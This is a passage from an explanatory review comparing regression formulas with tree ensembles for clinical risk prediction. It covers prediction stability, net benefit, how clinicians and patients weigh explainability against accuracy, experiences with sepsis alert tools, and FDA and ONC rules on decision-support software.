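The default forest was the least stable model in the table. A patient with an original risk of 10% could get anything from 0% to about 50% from the refitted forests, so the estimate is useless for a decision at a 10% threshold. Limiting the depth of the trees made the forest as stable as the lasso regression, but letting the software choose the settings made it less stable than either forest in the table. Developers who fit an ensemble to a small data set therefore need to choose cautious settings in advance.

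Recalibration can make a model worse when there are few patients. Riley and Collins held back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the shallow forest, leaving 452 to build it, and the average change rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points. This is a practical reason to prefer a formula in small studies, since an ensemble is more likely to need recalibration and there may be too few patients to estimate the correction.

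Regression models can also give unstable predictions for individual patients. With 752 patients, someone whose risk was 40% under the lasso model could get anywhere from about 20% to 60% from the refitted models. In a separate simulation with 5,000 patients, predictions for a person with a true risk of 50% still varied by about ten points in either direction. Adding 20 meaningless variables to the seven real ones raised the average change in the lasso model's predictions from 1.9 to 2.9 points.

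A published formula always gives the same patient the same number, but its coefficients don't show how much that number would change if the formula were developed again on a different sample. Post-hoc explanations don't show this either. Riley and Collins argue that if a model's predictions are unstable in this way, its SHAP values for individual patients will be unstable too and probably misleading.

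Unstable predictions do less harm when they stay far from the level of risk at which doctors would act. For people who have had a clot in a vein, that level may be somewhere between a 3% and a 20% risk of another clot, so a prediction that varies between 60% and 80% would not change the decision. Riley and Collins also point out that a model can benefit a population as a whole even if its predictions for individuals are unstable. A health service deciding how many people to treat could accept unstable individual predictions more easily than a patient deciding whether to take a drug for life.

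### Missed cases and small gains across millions of patients

A less accurate formula also harms people, although nobody can identify them afterwards. *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017) says that existing methods fail to identify many people who would benefit from preventive treatment, while others get treatment they don't need. If doctors used the invented formula instead of the ensemble for a million patients like those at Hospital A, they would miss 1,200 more people who go on to have a heart attack or stroke and treat 4,000 more who don't. With a drug that prevents one event in four, using the formula would lead to 300 extra heart attacks or strokes.

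The ensemble's total benefit depends on how often it goes wrong as it did at Hospital B, where its loss was more than four times its gain at Hospital A. If about one hospital in five had the same problem and did not notice, the losses there would cancel out the gains everywhere else. A health service that checks calibration at every site could expect to keep most of the benefit.

The gain is sometimes large enough to matter despite such problems. At Yale, eCARTv5 missed 66 more deteriorations than NEWS but raised about 41,500 fewer false alarms. NEWS would have the higher net benefit only if a missed deterioration were worse than about 630 false alarms. Few hospitals could accept that many false alarms to catch one more deterioration, because staff who answer them have less time for the patients who need care. A hospital choosing between these two scores has a good reason to prefer the ensemble.

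Net benefit is still calculated as if doctors always acted at the threshold and treatment worked equally well for everyone flagged, which can be far from what happens in practice. The first Epic sepsis model flagged 843 patients with sepsis at Michigan. Net benefit would count all of them as successes, though an alarm could have helped only 183.

A randomised trial would avoid these assumptions, but small gains are nearly impossible to detect in a trial. In the invented example, 6.60% of patients would have the event if doctors used the formula and 6.57% if they used the ensemble. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 11 million patients in each group. Trials are more practical where the expected gain is large, as with ward alarms, or where the outcome is common, such as alarms that staff have to answer.

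Before-and-after studies need fewer patients, but they compare two models only when a hospital replaces one with the other. The study that linked Epic's alerts to lower odds of dying from sepsis compared them only with having no alerts. Even if the alerts caused the whole improvement, the result doesn't show whether a more accurate model would have saved more patients.

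## How clinicians and patients weigh transparency against accuracy

A more accurate model helps patients only if doctors act on its predictions. If doctors and patients reject models that nobody can explain, that would be a reason to choose a formula even if it were less accurate. Surveys conflict on whether they do. Studies of how people use models are more consistent. Seeing how a model works seldom helps people catch its mistakes, and staff at two American hospitals came to trust opaque sepsis tools for reasons other than seeing how they worked.

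### What people say they prefer

Physicians tend to say they want explanations. In 2020, Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 of them about a hypothetical risk calculator based on machine learning. According to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 88% preferred explainable AI to AI without explanations. But the survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would trade for an explanation.

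Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, showed 1,027 Danish adults 12 sets of three imaginary hospital AI systems and asked them to pick the one they liked best from each set, or none. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers used the choices to work out how much each feature counted. Whether a physician or the system was responsible for the final decision had 46.8% of the total weight, the level of explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and performance only 6.6%.

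Having a doctor remain responsible for the decision carried the most weight, but this doesn't help to choose between a formula and an ensemble, because it is possible with either. Performance carried little weight partly because every system in the study was at least as good as a physician. The researchers left out worse systems because they thought hospitals would not introduce them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have made performance count for more.

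Each level of each feature has a published score, and a system's appeal is the sum of its scores. If two systems are otherwise the same, the odds of choosing one over the other are about e raised to the difference between their totals.

| Hypothetical system | Score for explanation | Score for performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As explainable as a physician's decision, and equally good | 1.106 | −0.319 | 0.787 |
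| Less explainable than a physician's decision, and equally good | −0.270 | −0.319 | −0.589 |
| No explanation, but significantly better than a physician | −0.836 | 0.267 | −0.569 |

By this rough calculation from average scores, people would choose the fully explained system over the better but unexplained one by about four to one, and would split evenly between the unexplained system and the partly explained one. A post-hoc explanation of an ensemble is probably closer to a partial explanation than to a full one.

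British citizens' juries came to a different conclusion. In February 2019, van der Veer and colleagues convened two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, for five days each. The jurors questioned expert witnesses and then voted on three kinds of system. The first could explain its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert and could show which variables mattered but not how. The third, a deep-learning system, was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

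For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system and five chose the random forest. For matching donated kidneys to patients, 33 chose the most accurate system and two chose the random forest. Going by the Danish scores, the two systems would have been nearly tied. The jurors cared about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up.

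The same jurors voted differently on uses of AI outside medicine. Only nine chose the most accurate system for recruiting staff, and eight chose it in a criminal justice scenario about reoffending. They thought that a rejected applicant or an offender could learn something from an explanation, whereas a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis. People's general views about explanation are therefore a poor guide to their views about explanation in medicine.

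### Why the answers differ

Jurors and Danish survey respondents received different information. Jurors heard five days of evidence, and the witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other scenarios, the witnesses were prospective users of the systems, such as recruiters. Van der Veer and colleagues list this difference as a limitation, and hearing from a waiting patient may well have made accuracy seem more important. The Danes answered an online questionnaire after reading a short introduction, which warned that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unjustly and can be hard to explain.

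The size of the accuracy gap also matters. Van der Veer and colleagues chose accuracy levels that would give the jurors clear choices, so the levels don't necessarily reflect how real systems perform. The strongest wording in the Danish options was "significantly better", without a number. Neither group had to consider a gap as small as the usual one between an ensemble and a good formula. In the hypothetical Hospital A example, the ensemble's advantage was equivalent to finding about 16 more true cases per 10,000 patients. Someone who would give up an explanation to avoid many wrong stroke diagnoses might not do so for a gain that small.

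Patients may not share doctors' reasons for wanting explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that patients already rely on someone else's judgement, while doctors may have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient. This could account for part of the difference between the jurors and the physicians in the 2020 survey.

Patients don't always put accuracy first. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a choice experiment by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explanation 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Patients who had used AI before leaned further towards explanation, at 29.5% against 16.0%. In the experiment, 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. But in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022),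 members of the public put accuracy first when they used a slider to trade it against explainability, after reading that more accurate AI is often less explainable.

All these answers are about hypothetical systems, and most concern AI that makes or suggests a diagnosis. They are weak evidence about what people want from a prediction of ten-year heart risk, where the patient has time to ask questions and may have to take a drug for decades.

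Clinicians give mixed answers when asked about particular tools. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes a test of CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. More than 87% of the health professionals said it was important to know how much each variable contributed. They rated the mathematics behind the model as significantly less important, and the statement that most of them strongly agreed with was about knowing how uncertain the model was. Neither a formula's coefficients nor SHAP values show that uncertainty.

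*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025) reports interviews about software that reads heart tracings. Most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, and one said, "I actually want to know less". The 14 Australian critical-care experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) did value explanations, mostly for complex or unfamiliar cases. Their trust also depended on the tool's accuracy and how well it fitted their work.

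### Whether people who can see the model catch its mistakes

A readable model could protect patients if its users noticed when it was wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with apartment prices. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model had either two or eight variables, and some participants could see its coefficients while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

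People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight variables. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because its estimates were on average more accurate than theirs.

The last two apartments were unusual, and the model valued them far too highly. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and gave no weight to the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who couldn't, even though the coefficients showed its cause. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices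 closer to the American average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the readable and opaque versions almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with the readable version corrected its errors better than in the first two experiments.

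The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and doctors know far more about patients than most people know about property. But the study is relevant to risk formulas because it isolates the effect of seeing the equation. It is also consistent with the pneumonia story, because the doctors who noticed the asthma rule were looking for faults and had time to think about each rule, while the study's participants were trying to get an answer. A formula can therefore be easier to audit before release without being any safer at the bedside. A warning that the patient is unusual may do more good there, and software can give one with either kind of model.

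### Experiments with clinicians

Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from a faulty model in the largest of these experiments, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. All saw AI predictions, and about half also saw explanations.

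Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations didn't prevent this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for the biased model openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

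This result applies only partly to risk prediction from tabular data. The explanations highlighted areas of an image, and clinicians had to work out what those areas meant. A list of SHAP values would name the variables, and "age over 80" may be easier to question than a highlighted patch of bone. The clinicians were also reading written cases and couldn't examine the patient, but they followed the model even though they had the information they needed to doubt it.

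In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians in Britain to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound picture. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's predictions and 14.3 days with explanations added, though the last improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians, like the apartment buyers, would have done better to follow it more often. Clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing them and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their estimates but didn't significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

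Nicolson and colleagues also cite two experiments on prescribing, which is closer to the use of a risk score. In one, by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' opinions of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much it influenced their prescriptions. In the other, explanations attached to wrong predictions made doctors' choices of antidepressants worse. These results are a good reason not to treat surveys about explanations as evidence of their effects.

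The experiments on tabular data are small. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025), ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, reviewed ten real cases with a model that used clinical and laboratory data and a chest X-ray to predict whether a Covid-19 patient needed a hospital bed. The clinicians compared three kinds of explanation and liked SHAP best because it was simple, ahead of a Bayesian network, which is interpretable by design. They agreed with the model's predictions 86% of the time on average. The researchers saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking, which also concerns the US Food and Drug Administration. Agreement is harmful only when the prediction is wrong, and the 86% figure doesn't separate wrong predictions from correct ones.

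*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) comes closest to comparing a simple rule with a more complex model. The 121 participants caught 10% of the strep infections using a conventional clinical prediction rule, and then about 60% with advice from an AI model. Along with the advice, one group saw the model's accuracy, another saw how much each symptom contributed, and a third saw similar past cases. All three groups caught between 60% and 62%, so explaining the advice worked no better than reporting the model's accuracy. Because the rule and the AI gave different advice, the gap between 10% and 60% isn't evidence that people prefer or better understand one kind of model.

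### How hospital staff came to trust opaque sepsis tools

Interviews suggest that clinicians may care less about how a prediction tool works once they have used one. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), clinicians at a health system preparing to introduce a sepsis alert asked to learn how the model was developed and which factors went into its predictions. Clinicians elsewhere who already used such a tool considered this information less important. Because the two groups were different people in different hospitals, the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

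In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States. The hospital was already using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model that learns patterns of sepsis from hospital records. None of the interviewees fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They didn't think knowing how it reached its result in a particular case would change their decisions. The tool could show which variables mattered most, but they had little time to look.

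Clinicians trusted TREWS mostly because they had seen how it behaved with different patients. Many also used it because a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or because they had read about its testing. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the doctor's own. TREWS raised an alarm only after a sign of organ failure, so a doctor could judge the alarm by examining the patient instead of the model.

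At five hospitals over two years, staff recorded an assessment for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, whereas users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Henry and colleagues warn that this enthusiasm may not be typical, because the clinicians were comparing TREWS with an older alert whose repeated false alarms had annoyed them, and almost any improvement would have been welcome.

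Duke University's hospital in North Carolina made no attempt to explain its model, Sepsis Watch, a neural network that recalculates each emergency patient's risk every hour. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built and evaluated the model, give two reasons for this choice. Regulations call for the same treatment whatever causes the sepsis, and experts often disagree about which patients have it. The team instead tested the model on local data, ran it silently for three months before launch and set up a registered clinical trial. It also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label, that reports the AUROC, lists situations in which the model should not be used and states that the model is not interpretable.

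At Duke, a nurse watches sepsis risk scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. About one in five of these patients has sepsis. The nurses soon began reading each patient's record before calling, without being told to, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. In effect, they supplied the explanation that the model lacked. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output doesn't need an explanation but that "clinical decisions do require explanations and justifications", and that connecting the output to the decision takes considerable work. A hospital that chooses an opaque model should include this staff time in its cost.

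The doctors who received the calls were less impressed than the nurses who made them. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Four of the 15 had helped develop the program. The nurses praised the program's accuracy, while the doctors said that it missed some important cases, raised false alarms and interrupted them. One doctor complained that a call came within an hour of every order for blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood. If the doctor was right, the model was partly detecting the doctor's own suspicion, as the first Epic sepsis model did when it used antibiotic orders. The doctor could have checked a published formula for a blood culture term, but with Sepsis Watch could only guess from the pattern of calls. Several doctors also wanted evidence of results,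 and asked for feedback on cases that the program had caught and they had missed.

These interviews weaken the claim that clinicians won't use a model they can't read, but they don't show that clinicians' trust was always justified. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers tested it, so colleagues' recommendations can spread a poor model as easily as a good one. Personal experience is also unreliable for uncommon events, since a doctor may see only a few true cases a month and never learn about those the model missed.

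### Why guidelines still use formulas

Unlike a large hospital, guideline writers need a risk model that works in thousands of clinics with different software and no data scientists. The American guideline on cholesterol-lowering drugs uses the PREVENT equations, and the British one uses QRISK. Both models give a single percentage that a doctor compares with a national threshold.

A national threshold makes sense only if the same patient gets the same risk estimate everywhere. Epic's second sepsis model, which each health system trains on its own records, needed a much lower threshold at Michigan than at Emory, so a guideline could not set one threshold for both. An expert committee could solve this by publishing one fixed tree ensemble for everyone to use. The need for a common threshold is therefore a reason to prefer fixed, public models, but not necessarily simple ones.

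Simplicity matters more for putting the model into practice. The PREVENT equations fit on a few printed pages, and any software company can program them without a licence or a live connection to hospital records. Programmers can still make mistakes, as the QRISK2 fault showed, but a pharmacist with a calculator can check the result for one patient. Few people would work out PREVENT by hand at the bedside because its equations are long, though nurses can do so with a points score such as NEWS, and doctors with 2HELPS2B. PREVENT is still quick to use at the bedside, because a doctor can type in a short list of routine facts, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, in about a minute.

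An ensemble that used the same facts would be just as quick, but it would probably gain very little. Ensembles do best with many variables and frequent measurements, while a guideline that must work in any clinic has to use a short list of routine measurements. This limit may be the best reason for choosing regression in a guideline, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preference for transparency. Li and colleagues preferred models like QRISK3 for other reasons, namely that they allow for censoring and that doctors can explain them.

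Teachers also benefit from a formula that stays the same. Krishnan and colleagues worked out the ages at which an average man or woman passes a treatment threshold under PREVENT, and a textbook can use those ages until the Heart Association replaces the equations. Retraining a tree ensemble could make the printed ages wrong without anyone noticing.

Doctors can show patients a percentage from any model, but a formula makes it easier to discuss how the risk changes with the patient's circumstances. For a diabetic patient with a systolic pressure of 140, turning 65 raises the predicted risk from 30% to 31% in the invented formula used earlier. In the toy model with three trees, the same birthday raises it from 25% to 33% because one tree splits patients at 65. An ensemble of hundreds of trees would have smaller jumps, but some could go in the wrong direction, and a doctor would struggle to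 explain to a patient why getting older had lowered the risk. Developers can prevent this by requiring that the predicted risk never fall with age, which most boosting programs allow.

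## What regulators require of a risk model

The rules for risk models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly concern what the software is for, how much time its user has, how well its developer tested it and what the developer tells users. A tree ensemble can meet all of these requirements, although a formula often meets them with less work. The rules don't support the claim, made by some supporters of formulas, that regulators won't accept a model nobody can read. Guideline writers do have practical reasons to choose formulas, such as needing one threshold that works in every clinic.

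### When a risk calculator is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the Act in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers or the agency itself. Software must meet all four of these criteria to stay outside device regulation:

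1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or sensors, or patterns in those signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

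None of the criteria mentions the type of model. The two about signals and medical information depend on the inputs. A laboratory result or a single blood pressure reading is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits are generally not a pattern. In one FDA example, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and warns staff that a patient is getting worse counts as a device. A program that added up a NEWS score every hour and alerted a doctor would closely resemble this example, however simple the arithmetic.

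The criterion about recommendations is a problem for most risk models. The FDA interprets it as covering software that offers options, not software that gives one specific answer, and a risk model usually gives a single number. The agency's 2022 guidance therefore treated a risk score for a particular disease as a device. The January 2026 guidance keeps this interpretation but adds an exception. If only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, gives a developer less security than an exemption in the statute because the agency can change it.

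The criteria also apply only to software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if it uses a short published formula. However, other FDA policies exempt some low-risk products from enforcement.

### The same prediction over ten years and over 24 hours

One of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion is very close to a heart-risk formula: software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood test that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA would regulate the same software as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the 24-hour version fails the criterion about independent review. A doctor considering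 a statin can take a week to look into the prediction, but a doctor who may have to prevent a heart attack tonight doesn't have that time.

The table gives more of the FDA's examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary inputs | Enforcement discretion | One appropriate answer, and time to review it |
| Does the same, but also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | Unsuitable inputs |
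| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | Helps doctors and patients plan before the operation |
| Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Device | Guides immediate action |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Specific answer for an urgent decision |
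| Predicts admission for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate | Device | Specific answer for an urgent decision |

Replacing a regression with trees, or the reverse, would not change the category of any of these examples. Epic's original sepsis model was a logistic regression and its successor is a tree ensemble, but both fit the description of a sepsis alarm.

This weakens the regulatory case for formulas where ensembles have their clearest advantage, in predicting which ward patients will get worse within a day. Software that raises alarms about such patients is a device whichever model it uses, so a hospital gains no exemption by choosing a formula. For ten-year heart risk, a developer who uses ordinary inputs may benefit from enforcement discretion with either kind of model, and the formula usually predicts about as well as an ensemble.

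### What a clinician must be able to review

People who believe that American rules require a readable model usually have the independent-review criterion in mind. It seems reasonable to think that a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation that comes from hundreds of trees. The FDA interprets the criterion less strictly. It recommends that the software or its labelling should:

- state the intended use, the intended users and the patients it is for
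- list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them and why they matter
- describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The FDA asks developers to describe their general approach, and accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an answer, alongside statistical modelling and expert panels. It asks for this background "regardless of the complexity of the software", and makes no exception for proprietary products. Developers can therefore use a complex model, but they are expected to explain even a simple one. They can also use a different approach, as long as the professional can still review the basis for the recommendation.

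The FDA's mammography example shows what the agency thinks is too little information. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The doctor has enough time and training to consider the advice. The FDA still treats the software as a device, for three reasons:

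- The doctor can't tell which information from the record or the radiologist's report the software used.
- The developer gives no details of whether the development and validation data were independent, such as how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.
- The doctor can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

A developer could correct all three faults without replacing the model by listing the inputs, publishing the missing details about the data and showing the key variables for each patient. For an ensemble, SHAP is an obvious way to show those variables. The FDA doesn't mention SHAP or say how precise this information must be, so a developer can't be sure that SHAP is enough.

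The FDA writes that this information helps a professional understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and a formula provides it more directly. With the invented formula, software could display what age, diabetes and blood pressure each add to a patient's log-odds, and the doctor could check the sum by hand. SHAP values also add up to the prediction, but the doctor could not recalculate them and would need to know which comparison group they came from.

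Simple software can fail the same criterion. In another of the FDA's examples, a program ranks treatments for depression by looking up reported outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It tells the doctor which facts it took from the patient's record, and the decision isn't urgent. Although the ranking is much easier to understand than a tree ensemble, the FDA still classes the program as a device because the developer doesn't give the doctor the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A regression with secret inputs and unpublished validation would probably fail for the same reason.

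The FDA also describes software that passes, including a program that uses the age and average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, such as a scan or a breathing test. The FDA does not ask the developer to publish an equation, but the program explains in plain language how the algorithm uses the two inputs, compares the patient with similar people in its database and warns when step counts are missing or vary a lot.

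The number of inputs may matter more than the type of model. The FDA wants developers to avoid overloading users and to put the most important information first. Software can easily show every input to an eight-variable formula, but the regression in the British study of emergency admissions kept 548 coefficients, so its developer would have to select and prioritise information much as the developer of an ensemble would.

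The statute refers to what the software is intended to enable, not to what doctors do with it. The FDA warns of automation bias, especially when a decision is urgent, and says some developers may need to test their software with users. But its guidance does not generally require developers to prove that doctors catch the model's mistakes, and in the experiments described earlier, people who saw explanations or coefficients often missed them.

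### Ensembles that the FDA has authorised

A developer whose software counts as a medical device can sell it after FDA review, even if the model isn't a readable formula. In 2024, the agency cleared eCARTv5, a boosted tree ensemble, based on tests at outside hospitals. Staff see only a score and don't need to read the trees.

Also in 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool from Prenosis. It combines up to 22 measurements, including blood tests, into a risk score and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Prenosis used De Novo review, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Developers of similar software can now apply for clearance by comparing their product with Sepsis ImmunoScore.

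Updates are harder for developers of ensembles. The FDA authorises a particular version of a device, and the developer generally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a developer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

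Such a plan can be short for a formula. A developer might propose adjusting only the constant, within stated limits, and checking calibration on recent patients before each release, so a reviewer can see exactly what will change. For a retrained ensemble, the plan has to rely on testing the model's results and set limits on how far its accuracy or its performance in any patient group may fall. A model that each hospital trains on its own records, as Epic's second sepsis model is, would need a plan that works at every hospital. The law permits this, but the developer has to do more testing.

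### Labels for predictive tools in health records

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software, recently required more information about predictive models than the FDA's guidance does, but it is about to drop the requirement. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare programmes. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

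ONC (2024) revised the certification rules for decision support in a regulation known as HTI-1. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists examples such as who developed and funded the tool, its intended and inappropriate uses, its training and test data, and whether it used particular demographic data. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description, sometimes called a model card or nutrition label, from within the software. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

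The requirement applied to the developer of the record software, not the hospital. The law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it covered predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of certified software. A tool counted as predictive if it had learned relationships from training data, so a logistic regression needed the same label as an ensemble. The 31 attributes did not include the model's equation or its trees. A developer therefore had to disclose where a model came from and how well it worked, but did not have to make it interpretable.

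In October 2026, ONC published a regulation, HTI-5, that removes both the labels and the duty to manage risk. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the whole rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. Developers still have to provide the labels until 28 December 2026, when the changes for predictive tools take effect. The text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), sets 1 January 2027 as the effective date for a few other provisions.

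ONC had proposed much larger cuts in December 2025. Its web page on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 criteria for removal. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but ONC kept its plan to end the labels.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The Department of Health and Human Services estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers every change in the rule, not only the labels. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*,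 ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI at the proposal stage.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the labels opposed removing them. Some argued that bedside clinicians were never the main readers, and that hospital committees used the labels when deciding whether to buy a tool and could later compare its results with the developer's promises. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the adjustments in HTI-5 while it was still evaluating the rule, but its short statement doesn't mention the labels.

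ONC is probably right about clinicians, since staff at the hospital that used the TREWS sepsis tool had little time to look at its explanations during care. But this is a weak reason to remove information that committees used. A committee with a label for Epic's first sepsis model could at least have asked why the label listed no external validation.

Removing the labels will matter less for a published formula, whether or not the record software includes it. The paper that introduced PREVENT describes the patients, the variables and the tests, and anyone can read it. This advantage comes from publication rather than simplicity. With a proprietary model, the hospital will have to get the same facts from the company. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and asking for them again after every update. A large hospital can probably insist on this more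 easily than a small clinic.

### The American duty not to discriminate

The federal anti-discrimination rule that ONC referred to (45 CFR 92.210) applies to health care providers, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding. They must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers automated and non-automated tools, so it includes a points score on a paper card as well as a tree ensemble.

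Since May 2025, these organisations must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. The inputs themselves aren't banned, so a clinic can still use PREVENT, which includes age and has separate equations for women and men. How much effort is reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources and on the information it received from the tool's developer.

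The rule remains in force. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves this rule as the only federal minimum for them once the labels end. HTI-5 will also make compliance harder, because the labels tell hospitals whether a tool uses certain demographic data, which hospitals need to know to carry out the first duty. After December 2026, hospitals will have to ask the developer or look for a published description.

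A hospital can identify the relevant inputs in a public formula in a minute and calculate their effect, as people did with the race term in the kidney-function equation. An ensemble's developer can list its inputs just as easily, but measuring the effect of one input requires running the model on many patients.

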